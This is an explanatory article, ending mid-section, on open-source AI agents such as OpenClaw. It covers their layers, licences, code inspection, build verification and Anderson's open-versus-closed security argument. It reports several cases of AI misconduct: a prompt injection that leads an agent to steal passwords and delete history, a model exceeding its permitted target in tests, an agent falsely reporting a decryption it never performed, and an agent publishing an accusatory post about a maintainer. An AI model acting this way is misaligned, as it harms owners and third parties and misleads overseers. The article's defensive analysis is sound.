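# Open-source AI agents: the arguments over inspection, local operation, data ownership and safety

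## The parts of an AI agent and what it means to release them openly

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and act on a person's accounts. For example, it can find an unpaid invoice and write to the customer, where a chatbot would explain how to chase the payment. Some of the most popular agents are open source, which means their makers publish the code and let anyone read it, change it and run it on their own computer. The best known is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people message through WhatsApp, Telegram and other apps. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, began it as a weekend project in November 2025.

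Supporters of open-source agents say that users can check what the agents do, keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one company. Critics say that the agents endanger their owners and other people. Some of the disagreement comes from treating an agent as a single object. An agent has several parts, which different people make and release on different terms, and an argument that holds for one part can fail for another.

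### One message, from phone to memory

Suppose someone texts their OpenClaw agent: "Which of my invoices are overdue? Put a reminder on my to-do list."

The message goes first to the gateway, a small server on the user's own machine. All sessions, tools and messaging channels pass through it, according to a history of the project in the Russian security magazine Xakep. The harness, which is all the ordinary software around the model, includes the gateway and does nearly everything in this example.

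OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation page describes step by step what the harness does next. The harness gives the run an identifier and puts it in a queue, because two simultaneous runs in one conversation could overwrite each other's work. Then it builds the prompt, the complete text that the model will receive. The prompt contains OpenClaw's standing instructions, a description of the available skills, some files from the agent's workspace and the conversation so far. Some of those files are the agent's memory. According to the documentation's memory page, the harness loads one file with the user's preferences and another with lasting facts and decisions. When the user starts a new session, it also loads the notes dated today and yesterday.

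The harness sends this text to the model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the incoming text to produce more text. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenClaw uses Anthropic's Claude Opus by default, Xakep reports, but also accepts other commercial models and models that run on the user's own machine through a program named Ollama.

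The model can only return text. That text is either an answer or a tool call, which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* defines as a structured request to run a specific tool with specific parameters. For the invoices, the first reply would probably be a request to list the files in a folder. Nothing happens on the computer until the harness reads the request and runs the tool. The harness then adds the result to the conversation as a new message. The model receives the whole conversation again, including the new result, and returns the next request, such as opening a file or adding an item to the to-do list. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness normally treats it as the answer and sends it to the phone.

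This cycle is fairly standard. Anthropic documents the same round of prompt, tool request, execution and repetition for its own agent software, and Nous Research's *Agent loop* describes a nearly identical one for the open-source Hermes Agent.

The moment between the request for a tool call and its execution matters most for safety, because the harness can still block the call. An OpenClaw user can install a plugin that examines each call before it runs, and no later check can undo a block. Without such checks, a single text message can set off a lot of activity, since OpenClaw by default stops a run only after 48 hours.

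The reminder in the example needs a skill. OpenClaw's *Skill format* defines a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds instructions for the agent, and optional scripts or other files. The documentation's example is a skill for the task manager Todoist. Its header lists a common download program and the secret key to the user's Todoist account as requirements. The harness can execute a tool, while a skill is mostly text that enters the prompt and influences which tools the model calls.

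When the run ends, the harness saves a transcript of the session. Memory is smaller and more selective, and consists of plain text files. The model's weights do not change between sessions, and according to OpenClaw's memory page, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". If the agent noted that a customer always pays late, that note is in a file the user can open, correct or delete. The gateway also keeps an audit log of which tools ran and how each call ended, but the log omits the prompts, parameters and results, so users have to read the transcript to find out what the agent did.

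Commercial assistants have the same parts. The developer aittalam (2026) complains in *Own your AI agent* that people used to load an open model into a bare chat window, ask it a few questions and compare it with ChatGPT or Claude. Those commercial products were models with retrieval, tools, memory and a lot of engineering around them. A fair test would give the open model the same additions.

### Open source, source-available, open-weight

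Software is open source if its licence lets anyone use, study and modify it, and share it with or without changes. The MIT licence, which is common in this field, is one of the shortest and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Other open-source licences require more. Remote OpenClaw, a vendor's blog, contrasts MIT with the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to publish the modifications.

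Source-available software can look like open-source software because its code is public, but its licence does not grant one of the open-source freedoms, often commercial use or resale. This hardly matters to a user who only wants to see what an agent does with their email, but it may determine whether a company can build a product on the agent.

A model is called open-weight when its developer publishes the file of weights, usually without the training data. The four freedoms fit such a model rather badly. Anyone with enough hardware can run it or change it by training it further, and can pass it on if the licence permits, but studying it is difficult. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read, whereas a file of weights is billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do with a given email. Without the training data, users also cannot retrace how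 the model came to behave as it does. In this respect an open-weight model is more like a free copy of a finished program than like the program's source code.

"Open" has one more meaning, which causes confusion in the security literature. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on "open agentic systems", where "open" means that outside developers can add tools. The definition also includes a model that plans, tools that can change things, a memory, and the power to execute commands on a user's machine or in the cloud. It doesn't include licences, so the paper lists Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot as open systems alongside OpenClaw. A finding about "open agents" in this sense may apply to all agents with plugins.

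### Which layers are open

The table compares OpenClaw, Hermes Agent (made by the company Nous Research) and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, layer by layer.

| Layer | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | MIT licence | MIT licence | Anthropic's own product; outsiders can write extensions |
| Skills | MIT-0 licence for everything on ClawHub, the project's public skill collection | More than 70 come with the program; the agent writes others | Anthropic's official skills are proprietary, by one account |
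| Model | User's choice: Claude Opus by default, other commercial models, or a local model | User's choice: models on subscription, or a local model | Claude, a commercial model |
| Memory | Text files on the user's disk | Text files on the user's disk | Text files, partly the user's own and partly the agent's notes |

The two MIT entries come from the projects themselves. OpenClaw's *Credits* names the OpenClaw Foundation as copyright holder, and the licence notice for Hermes Agent is at the foot of Nous Research's *The Agent That Grows With You*. That page also offers subscriptions at $20, $100 and $200 a month, with paid models and an agent hosted in the cloud. Nous gives the harness away and charges for these services. Subscribers reach the models through a service described in Nous Research's *Nous Portal*, which offers the company's own Hermes 4 models and more than 280 others. Nous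 picks the supplier behind each model and may change it over time. In this set-up the harness is fully open, but the model that chooses the agent's next step is a rented service. The same user could instead follow Ollama's instructions and run the same harness, under the same licence, with a model on their own computer.

Even the harness may come from more than one maker. An OpenClaw user can plug in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to run the loop for OpenAI's models. Codex then handles the connection to the model, including time limits and retries, while OpenClaw still handles messages and its own plugins. That user would learn only part of what happens to a message by reading OpenClaw's code.

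Skills have the most unusual terms. Anyone who publishes on ClawHub must accept MIT-0, a version of the MIT licence that doesn't require naming the author, and ClawHub allows neither other licences nor paid skills. Anthropic's official skills seem to be much more restricted. In *Licensing AI Agent Skills*, a contributor to the License-discuss mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that approves open-source licences, writes that their licence forbids extraction, derivative works and distribution. This is one person's reading, not a ruling by the Initiative. The same contributor wonders whether anyone can own a skill at all, citing the US Copyright Office's view that prompts alone give a person too little control for copyright. The argument looks weak, because "control" here appears to mean control over a machine's output, whereas a skill is a text that somebody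 wrote and may well be protected like any other manual.

A company can make an agent's memory readable without publishing any code. Use Apify's *What Is Hermes Agent?* describes Hermes Agent's memory as two text files that the user can open and edit, with the session history in a small database. Anthropic describes much the same arrangement for Claude Code, where users write standing instructions in plain text and the agent adds notes from their corrections.

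A user can assemble an almost entirely open agent with OpenClaw or Hermes Agent as the harness, skills licensed under MIT-0, and an open-weight model running on their own hardware. The model's training data would usually still be unpublished. The default OpenClaw installation combines an open harness with a closed model, Claude Opus.

### How OpenClaw grew

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, traced OpenClaw's names by running a script over its history. The project began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and became CLAWDIS, then Clawdbot, then Moltbot, then OpenClaw. The last two changes took less than a week, in late January 2026. According to OpenClaw's own chronicle, Clawdbot became Moltbot after a "polite email" from Anthropic about trademarks, because the old name was close to "Claude". Xakep reports that Anthropic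 threatened to sue. Moltbot lasted three days, and both accounts say the name was dropped because it was awkward to pronounce.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 117,532 stars for OpenClaw on 30 January, little more than two months after the project started. A star is a bookmark on the code-hosting site GitHub, so it measures interest better than use. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 stars by 26 August, along with 81,000 forks, which are copies that other people can develop on their own. Hermes Agent, which is a few months older, had 44,612 stars in April, according to Ecosyste.ms. Xakep reports that Steinberger built OpenClaw within weeks, with AI writing the code and, by his own admission, without much testing or thought for security. Analysts later found hundreds of thousands of running copies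 that anyone on the internet could reach.

In February 2026 Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" as an open-source project with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation is now an American non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenClaw's leaders promise to keep the code under the MIT licence and compare the project to Switzerland, neutral ground for every model and laboratory.

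The foundation's ties to OpenAI complicate its neutrality, as the announcement acknowledges. Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones, while employed at OpenAI, where he has a team working on shared product improvements. OpenAI is also a major donor, though the University of Michigan gives more. These ties don't affect the licence, so if the project began to favour OpenAI's interests, anyone could continue developing the existing code without the foundation. They would, however, have to find their own maintainers, security reviewers and funding.

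### The case for openness and the case against it

The argument for open agents comes down to five claims, and each has somebody who holds it.

- People can trust an agent more if outsiders can inspect its code. OpenClaw's maintainers take this line in their account of doing OpenClaw's security work in public, where volunteers review patches and automatic scanners check each change.
- An agent that runs on the user's own hardware protects the user's data. The OpenClaw Foundation recommends NVIDIA's NemoClaw package on this ground, since it installs OpenClaw together with open models for a "private, always-on" agent.
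- Whoever holds an agent's data controls it. When he announced his move to OpenAI, Steinberger wrote that the project would remain a place for people who want to own their data.
- Open parts make an agent's results repeatable. Here aittalam comes closest, with a complaint about the inconsistent performance of commercial models. That is some way short of an argument that open ones behave the same every time.
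- The right to modify an agent prevents dependence on its supplier. For aittalam a commercial AI service need not be bad in itself, but depending on one for everything is.

Each claim depends on a different layer. Inspection mainly concerns the harness and reveals little about the model. Protection of data depends on where the model runs, which no licence settles. Control over data concerns memory and transcripts, and Claude Code's text files already provide some of it. Repeatability needs fixed weights, which a harness under the MIT licence does not guarantee if the supplier behind it can change. Modification depends most directly on licences.

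There are two claims against all this. One is that the people who run such agents get hurt. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with an invented example in which a developer asks OpenClaw to summarise the recent problem reports on a software project. A stranger has hidden instructions in one of the reports, and the agent follows them. It reads the developer's cloud passwords, sends them away and deletes the project's history. This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in an email, web page or file for an instruction. The log would contain only a series of ordinary tool calls. Chen and colleagues also cite audits from April to September 2025 that found exploitable weaknesses in Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and several other agents. The danger comes from giving a model that reads strangers' text access to tools with the owner's full powers. It cannot come from publication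 alone, since these agents include commercial products.

The other claim is that people use these agents against third parties, or leave them to act against third parties unattended. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an account that was apparently an OpenClaw agent. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The harm there was to a volunteer's reputation and patience. Chen and colleagues mention a much more serious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group reportedly used an agent for espionage against roughly thirty targets in September 2025, with most steps running automatically. That agent was Claude Code, so the attackers did not need an open-source harness. Critics of open release have to establish its marginal risk,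 the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it.

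## Inspectability: what reading an agent's code shows and what it cannot show

A program is inspectable if people outside the company that makes it can read its code without asking permission and check what it does. An agent's inspectable parts are mostly the harness and the skills, because nobody can read a file of weights the way they can read code.

Companies offer other kinds of openness that are easy to confuse with access to the code. A transparency report is the maker's own account of its product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, covers the company's tests for prompt injection and for deceiving users. In an outside audit, the maker lets an outsider examine the product, and the public relies on the auditor. The same card has sections on evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. An explanation of a model's reasoning concerns one answer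 and usually consists of text the model wrote on the way to it, which can leave out what actually produced the answer. About 27 pages of the card cover monitorability, roughly how well an observer can catch bad behaviour by reading what the model writes and does.

An agent can be well documented while its code stays closed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which describes agents using what their makers publish, chose Claude Code as its sample entry because none of its fields were empty.

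### What a reader finds in a harness

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven harnesses, including OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex. Much of what they report would be hard to learn just by using the agents.

The harness builds the prompt, so its code contains the prompt's standing instructions and the rules for what else to include. Hermes Agent's main memory file holds at most 2,200 characters, and the harness copies it into the prompt once per session. A note that the agent saves mid-session therefore doesn't enter the prompt until the next session.

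Permission checks are also readable. A Codex rule can let the command "git status", which only displays information, run without asking the user. The rule may include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex tests them each time it loads the rule. Hermes Agent scans project instruction files for signs of prompt injection and rejects the whole file if it finds any. But when Hermes runs commands directly on the user's machine, it puts no operating-system barrier around them.

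Readers can also trace how an agent handles data. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, removes passwords and access keys from a command's environment before running it. OpenClaw's Active Memory plugin runs a second agent before each main reply, so one text message can cause more model calls than its sender would expect. Readers can also find telemetry, the usage data that a program reports to its maker, because the code has to collect it and send it to an address.

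### The argument from inspection to trust

Supporters of open agents conclude from these facts that open agents deserve more trust than closed ones. Each step of their argument is weaker for agents than for ordinary software, though some steps are weaker than others. They assume that somebody competent reads the code, that the program on the user's machine is the one they read, and that the code determines how the agent behaves. Readers can then find out how the agent behaves and warn everybody else if something is wrong, which nobody can do for a closed agent.

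### Who reads the code

Nobody seems to have measured how often people read a harness or a skill before installing it, so the evidence is indirect.

Barbaste and colleagues count about 1.1 million lines of code in the Codex harness and about 642,000 in Hermes Agent. A careful reviewer might read 400 lines an hour, so Hermes would take one person some 1,600 hours, or most of a working year. Barbaste and colleagues are specialists who were studying this code for a paper, and they used AI for part of the reading, but their April 2026 edition still contained mistakes. It gave the wrong language for Codex's permission rules and apparently overlooked Active Memory, which was already in the OpenClaw release under study. Such work is also fairly rare. Of the 50 papers in the review by Chen and colleagues, three are audits and eleven present attacks.

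Skills are much shorter, and a user could read most of them in a few minutes each. ClawSecure, a security vendor, audited more than 2,890 of the most popular OpenClaw skills. It found substantive vulnerabilities in 41.7% of them, and 883 skills had at least one that it rated high or critical (Underhill, 2026, *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities*). If that is even half right, either few users read popular skills or few know what to look for. However, ClawSecure has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Its finding that 99.3% of the skills lacked a config.json file listing their permissions probably means less than it seems to, because OpenClaw's own format puts a skill's requirements in the header of SKILL.md.

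The argument doesn't require every user to read the code, however, because one competent person who raises the alarm protects everyone. OpenClaw's maintainers have volunteers and automatic scanners checking changes. It is fairly plausible that someone will catch a problem in the main code of a famous project, but mostly wishful thinking to expect this for a skill that a few dozen people use.

### Whether the code that runs is the code somebody read

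Most users download and run a package that somebody else built from the public source code, and they have to trust that the two match.

A signed release gives users partial assurance about the file they download. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the key signed the file and nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the file matches the published source, and a publisher whose build machine is infected will sign the infected file.

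Reproducible builds let people check whether a program's official download matches its published source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and uses the same tools gets the same file, byte for byte. Several people can then build the program independently and compare hashes with the official download. A mismatch means that something other than the source code affected the package. Many causes are harmless, such as the time of the build or the order in which a computer lists its files, and developers have to remove them one by one.

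Even a perfect match leaves the tools themselves. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this point in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is the program that translates source code into the instructions a processor executes. Thompson described how to corrupt one in stages:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, when it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will notice.
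2. Add a second change, so that when the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Build this compiler, install it, and delete both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but compilers are normally built with an earlier version of themselves, so the installed compiler puts both changes into each new version it builds. Reading the source of the login program and the compiler would not reveal either change. Even reproducible builds will match if everyone uses the same corrupt compiler.

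David A. Wheeler later developed a test called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source and the build is reproducible, the final file will be identical to the suspect compiler. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way.

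A more mundane problem is that an agent's code keeps changing. Corelight, a network security company, found an example in its own lab, reported in Help Net Security's *Week in review*. An administrator had set a tool server (a program that offers tools to agents) to run one fixed release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the outside packages a program loads, although nobody had changed its configuration. A review of the setup in the first week would not have covered the later changes.

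Skills also change after review. When ClawSecure began monitoring OpenClaw skills continuously, it detected changes in 35 of them within 24 hours. By the time of Underhill's report, 22.9% of the tracked skills had changed since their first scan. A changed hash doesn't imply an attack, since correcting a spelling mistake also changes the hash. The project was also less than three months old in February 2026, and developers revise new projects constantly. Still, the first scan was out of date for nearly a quarter of these skills. Users can keep the copy they reviewed and refuse updates, but they will then miss security fixes.

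Reviews of whole harnesses become outdated almost as quickly. Barbaste and colleagues compared releases from April and July 2026 and had to revise three of the general observations they had published in April.

### Why the code does not settle the behaviour

An ordinary invoicing program contains the condition for sending a reminder, so a reader who finds that line knows when reminders go out. An agent's code instead sends text to a model and carries out the tool call that comes back. Mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent for research, does this in roughly 100 lines. A programmer can read them in a few minutes and still have little idea what the agent will do with a given task. Mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on a standard test of software repair are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger, so most of its ability presumably comes from the model.

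A different model can therefore change an agent's behaviour without any change to the harness. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, but reading the harness code would not reveal a difference of that size.

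Some permission checks have the same weakness because they rely on a model's judgement. Mario Zechner's slides *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself* (2025) quote the prompt with which Claude Code asked one model to judge commands that another had proposed. The judge had to return a fixed warning if it suspected a hidden second command. One example in the prompt is a command that looks like a routine file comparison but sends a file of secrets to another website. Codex has a similar check, which refuses the command if the reviewing model takes too long or returns a malformed answer. A reader can confirm from the code that such a check exists, when it applies and what happens if it fails to produce an answer, but not whether the model will recognise a particular malicious command. By contrast, ordinary code applies Codex's rule for "git status", so the outcome follows from the text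 of the rule.

Skills consist largely of plain language, which makes them easy to read but makes their effects hard to predict. If an email skill contains the instruction "archive anything unimportant", a user can understand it without knowing whether the agent will archive a message from the tax office. That depends on how the model interprets the instruction, which may change from one week to the next. Skills can also contain deliberately malicious instructions that may look harmless.

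Chen and colleagues conclude that, for agents on open-ended tasks, neither analysis of the code nor any limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour. They suggest that owners treat an agent like a partly trusted human assistant, limiting its powers and planning how to recover from its mistakes. That seems right, but the code is still worth reading, because the limits on the agent's powers are mostly in the harness.

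### What logs add

Logs show some of what the code cannot, because they record what the agent did in a particular run. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, adds every event to a permanent log that lets users replay a session. When a conversation in Hermes Agent grows too long for the model, the harness summarises it, starts a new session linked to the old one, and keeps the old one in full. Closed agents can have good logs too. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists settings for where the program stores transcripts, how long it keeps them and whether it writes them at all.

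A log's usefulness depends on what it contains. In Chen and colleagues' example of the poisoned problem report, the log contains only ordinary-looking tool calls. A full transcript would also include the report and its hidden instruction, and a reader could work out what had happened. OpenClaw's transcripts are ordinary files in the user's home folder, so an agent with permission to run commands there could in principle edit them. An owner worried about this can copy the transcripts to another machine as they grow.

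An agent's own description of its work is no substitute for a record made by the harness. The security company Quarkslab tested how well Claude Code could recover information hidden in protected programs. In one case the agent came across the file with the answer, then described a decryption it had never carried out. Such a record would have shown which file it opened.

### An email agent, question by question

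Suppose an open-source agent reads its owner's email, sorts it and replies to routine messages, using a model the owner rents from a company. The owner may want to know several things about the agent.

| Question | Answer in the code? | Answer in the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Can it send an email without asking first? | Yes, together with the owner's settings | Only whether it has done so |
| Which company's model receives the emails? | Yes, together with the settings | Usually |
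| Does the harness report usage data to its maker? | Yes | Usually not |
| Which emails did it open yesterday? | No | Yes |
| What did it write to the landlord? | No | Yes |
| Why did it file an invitation as junk? | No | In part: the transcript has the text the model received, but not what in it tipped the decision |
| Will it obey an instruction hidden in tomorrow's email? | No | No |
| Does the model company keep copies of the emails? | No | No |

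The last two are probably the ones the owner cares about most. For the email with the hidden instruction, the best available evidence is a large number of trials, which show only how often the model obeys it. The owner can learn more from the harness by checking what the model could do if it obeyed. If the agent has a tool for writing drafts but no way to send them, the code is enough to establish that the model can't mail the owner's documents to a stranger. An agent that can also run commands and find the email password could send the message without a sending tool, but someone who reads the harness can check for that.

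The question about copies depends on the company's servers, and the owner has only a contract and a privacy policy to go on.

### Reading agents whose makers keep the code closed

A closed harness limits what outsiders can study. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, left out Claude Code, Windsurf, GitHub's Copilot Workspace and the part of Cursor that runs on its maker's servers because their code was not available. A company can also follow an open agent with a closed one. Google developed Gemini CLI in public under an open-source licence, then announced a successor, Antigravity CLI, without publishing its source.

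But "closed" is a matter of degree. Zechner was quoting Claude Code's internal prompts in September 2025, and at the end of March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of the whole harness. According to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked* (2026), a developer's account from the day, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a 59.8-megabyte file that translates the scrambled code customers receive back into the code Anthropic's programmers wrote. The file contained about 512,000 lines of code from 1,900 source files. Chaofan Shou, whom *Inside Claude Code* identifies as an intern at a blockchain start-up, found it and published the code. Anthropic withdrew the package and blamed the leak on human error in packaging. By then developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another leak,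 about an unreleased model, had happened days earlier.

People who read Claude Code's source found behaviour that customers would not have guessed. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the program searched users' messages for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and apparently logged that the user was annoyed. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the code, told the magazine that the signal had no effect on the model's replies and only helped Anthropic notice whether a release was frustrating people. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, counted more than 120 companies that Anthropic's programmers had named in the code. Claude Code could display a listed company's results neatly while showing a competitor's as raw data.

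The code also contained a mode that removes Anthropic's internal names, and even the words "Claude Code", from contributions to public projects so that they look like a human's work. The build process appears to empty that function in the copies customers receive, leaving it to Anthropic's own staff, but many people misread the code and thought customers' copies did this too. Anthropic could turn other features on or off from its servers.

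The leaked code also went out of date. Barbaste and colleagues had to use the March code for their study, and they warn that version 2.1.206, which Anthropic was distributing by July, may differ.

AI agents are getting good at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from the file its maker ships, so nobody needs to wait for another accident to see how a closed program works. In November 2026 the security company Intezer described how its agents had rebuilt the source code of the workplace chat program Slack, of Apple's Finder and of a piece of malware, work summarised in Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026). Slack's program contains more than 500,000 functions, most of them from other people's libraries, which Claude identified first. The rebuilt version ran well enough for the researchers to add automatic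 text completion. Intezer gives precise figures only for the malware. A comparison tool scored the copy as 92.8% similar to the original, and the copy is about 3,100 lines long. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps, and Intezer did not publish what any of this cost or how long it took.

Such a copy is less useful than the original source because it lacks the programmers' comments, but it may be good enough for finding out what a program sends and where.

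AI models are quickly getting better at analysing compiled programs. In February 2026, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues) tested models on compiled programs containing backdoors, which give an attacker secret access. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them, and most models also raised many false alarms. SRE-Bench, a harder test introduced in August in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), requires an agent to work out what a program does from the compiled file alone. According to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges in one attempt, up from 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools for this work are easy to get. *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that one open-source project,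 which connects coding agents to professional reverse-engineering software, has over 200,000 stars on GitHub.

Program size is still an obstacle. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) found three models that matched the best human on two small programs. But of the 4,000 real programs it measured, between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on type, were too long for a model to take in at once, even with room for a million tokens (word fragments). Makers can also scramble their code, which Intezer recommends. When Quarkslab tested this, scrambling delayed the agent by about 45 minutes on average.

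An open licence still has advantages over these methods. Readers of an open agent's code can see the current version on the day it appears, discuss it in public and propose corrections, without worrying whether the maker's terms forbid this. But outsiders can now also inspect the part of a closed agent that runs on the customer's machine.

An agent's code does not show what happens on the servers it connects to. Intezer's agents could not download Slack's server software, so they wrote a substitute by watching the real program's network traffic and reading Slack's documentation. People who read the leaked Claude Code could see that it recorded users' annoyance, but not what Anthropic did with the records. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Scientific American that this was a separate question of governance, because a signal collected for one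 purpose can end up being used for another. Similarly, someone who runs an open harness with a rented model cannot see what the model's provider does with the emails the agent passes on.

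## Does public code help defenders or attackers more?

Anyone who finds a flaw in a public harness can report it or exploit it. Supporters of open source expect the reports to outweigh the attacks. They often quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough readers, somebody will spot each mistake. Opponents reply that attackers also read the code, and that an agent with access to its owner's email and files is a valuable target.

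In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that public code helps attackers and defenders equally, and that under fairly ordinary assumptions the two effects cancel.

### Why a shared speed-up cancels out

The argument relies on a model that engineers use to predict how often a program will fail after a given amount of testing. An attacker is in effect another tester, who tries things until something breaks but doesn't repair it. The model has four steps.

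1. Each bug has a rate p, the chance that one random test triggers it. A bug with a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,000 tests to turn up.
2. The chance that a bug survives t tests is about e^(−pt). The bug in step 1 has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tests and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.
3. A bug adds p × e^(−pt) to the chance that the next test fails, which is its rate times its chance of survival. This is tiny for easy bugs, because testers have already removed them, and tiny for very hard ones, because hardly any test triggers them. Most of the danger comes from bugs whose rate is near 1/t.
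4. The sum over all bugs is about K/t, where K depends on how bad the code was at the start.

Anderson derives the last step by an analogy with thermodynamics. The simplest case is a program with about the same number of bugs in every tenfold band of difficulty. Ten times as much testing clears one band and leaves about as many bugs in the next, each ten times harder to trigger, so the program fails a tenth as often.

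Suppose K is 10, a test takes an hour, and testers who can read the code have put in 10,000 hours. The program then fails about once in 1,000 hours, so attackers who can also read the code need about 1,000 hours to find a flaw that the testers missed. Now suppose that hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the argument, Anderson cites an estimate that λ is 3 to 5 for mature software, and the table uses 4.

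| Who can read the code | What the 10,000 hours of testing are worth | Hours an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Nobody | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Attackers only | 2,500 | 250 |

When nobody can read the code, attackers are four times slower, but the testers were four times slower too and left more bugs behind.

Makers of closed software hope for the third row, since their own staff can read the code. Anderson expected that advantage to fade. If fifty employees tested a product for a year, they would spend about 100,000 hours on it. If 20,000 customers then used a trial version all day for another year, they would spend 40 million. Even if λ were 100, the customers' hours would be worth 400,000 hours of testing with the code. People without the code would have done most of the useful testing, and the program would be close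 to the second row. If its code then leaked, as Claude Code's did in March, it would move towards the last row.

### What the model assumes

The cancellation requires many independent bugs that people find at random and developers fix immediately. Anderson calls this an ideal world and treats the theorem as a guide to what matters in the real one. The empirical evidence in the paper is thin. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux and, under the model, should have been that much more reliable, but each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson guesses that Linux made up the gap with better code or better testing.

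Attackers have one advantage whether or not the code is public. If a program has a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find, an attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is one in a thousand.

AI speeds up both attackers and defenders, so in the long run its effects cancel out, as those of opening the code do. But the speed-up is sudden, so attackers gain at first. Suppose the testers in the first example have done 10,000 hours of testing and now work 100 hours a week, while the attackers work 10 and find a flaw about once in 100 weeks. Then AI makes everyone 100 times as fast. The earlier testing was done at the old speed, so the attackers start finding a flaw a week. If the defenders fix everything they find, after nine weeks the attackers' rate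 falls to one flaw every ten weeks, but it takes almost two years to return to one every 100 weeks.

Defenders would go from finding one flaw every ten weeks to finding ten a week at first. If they could fix only one a week, starting with the easiest, attackers would still be finding one every two or three weeks after nine weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show why the speed of repair matters so much at the moment.

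### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, stopped publishing its code in April 2026 after five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gives security as the only reason. Pumfleet argues that breaking into an application used to take a skilled hacker and a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI scan a public codebase for weaknesses. Being open, Pumfleet says, is increasingly like handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault".

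Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked its model Mythos Preview to find a way to run commands on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

The case for the conclusion is also stronger now than Anderson's reasoning allowed in 2002. In-house testing no longer has to be small, because a company can buy thousands of hours of AI code-reading and keep the code to itself, which puts it in the third row of the table. This works best for a company like Cal.com, whose main product runs on its own servers, where attackers can't download the program. When a harness runs on the customer's computer, AI agents can now rebuild much of its source from the shipped file. For these closed agents, λ is probably shrinking towards 1, and hiding the code helps less each year.

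In a post on OpenClaw's blog from about the same time, Peter Steinberger draws the opposite conclusion from the same increase in AI-assisted bug-hunting. He argues that being open made the project safer quickly, because the companies that use it in production now help secure it. A scheduling company with fewer famous users might not attract that help.

Cal.com still publishes a version named Cal.diy under the MIT licence. Its production code now differs considerably from Cal.diy, with new login and data-handling systems, but if attackers find a flaw in the code the two still share, they can try it on Cal.com. Anderson had wished for studies of a program that split into an open and a closed version, and Cal.com may have created such a program.

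### The price of a flaw

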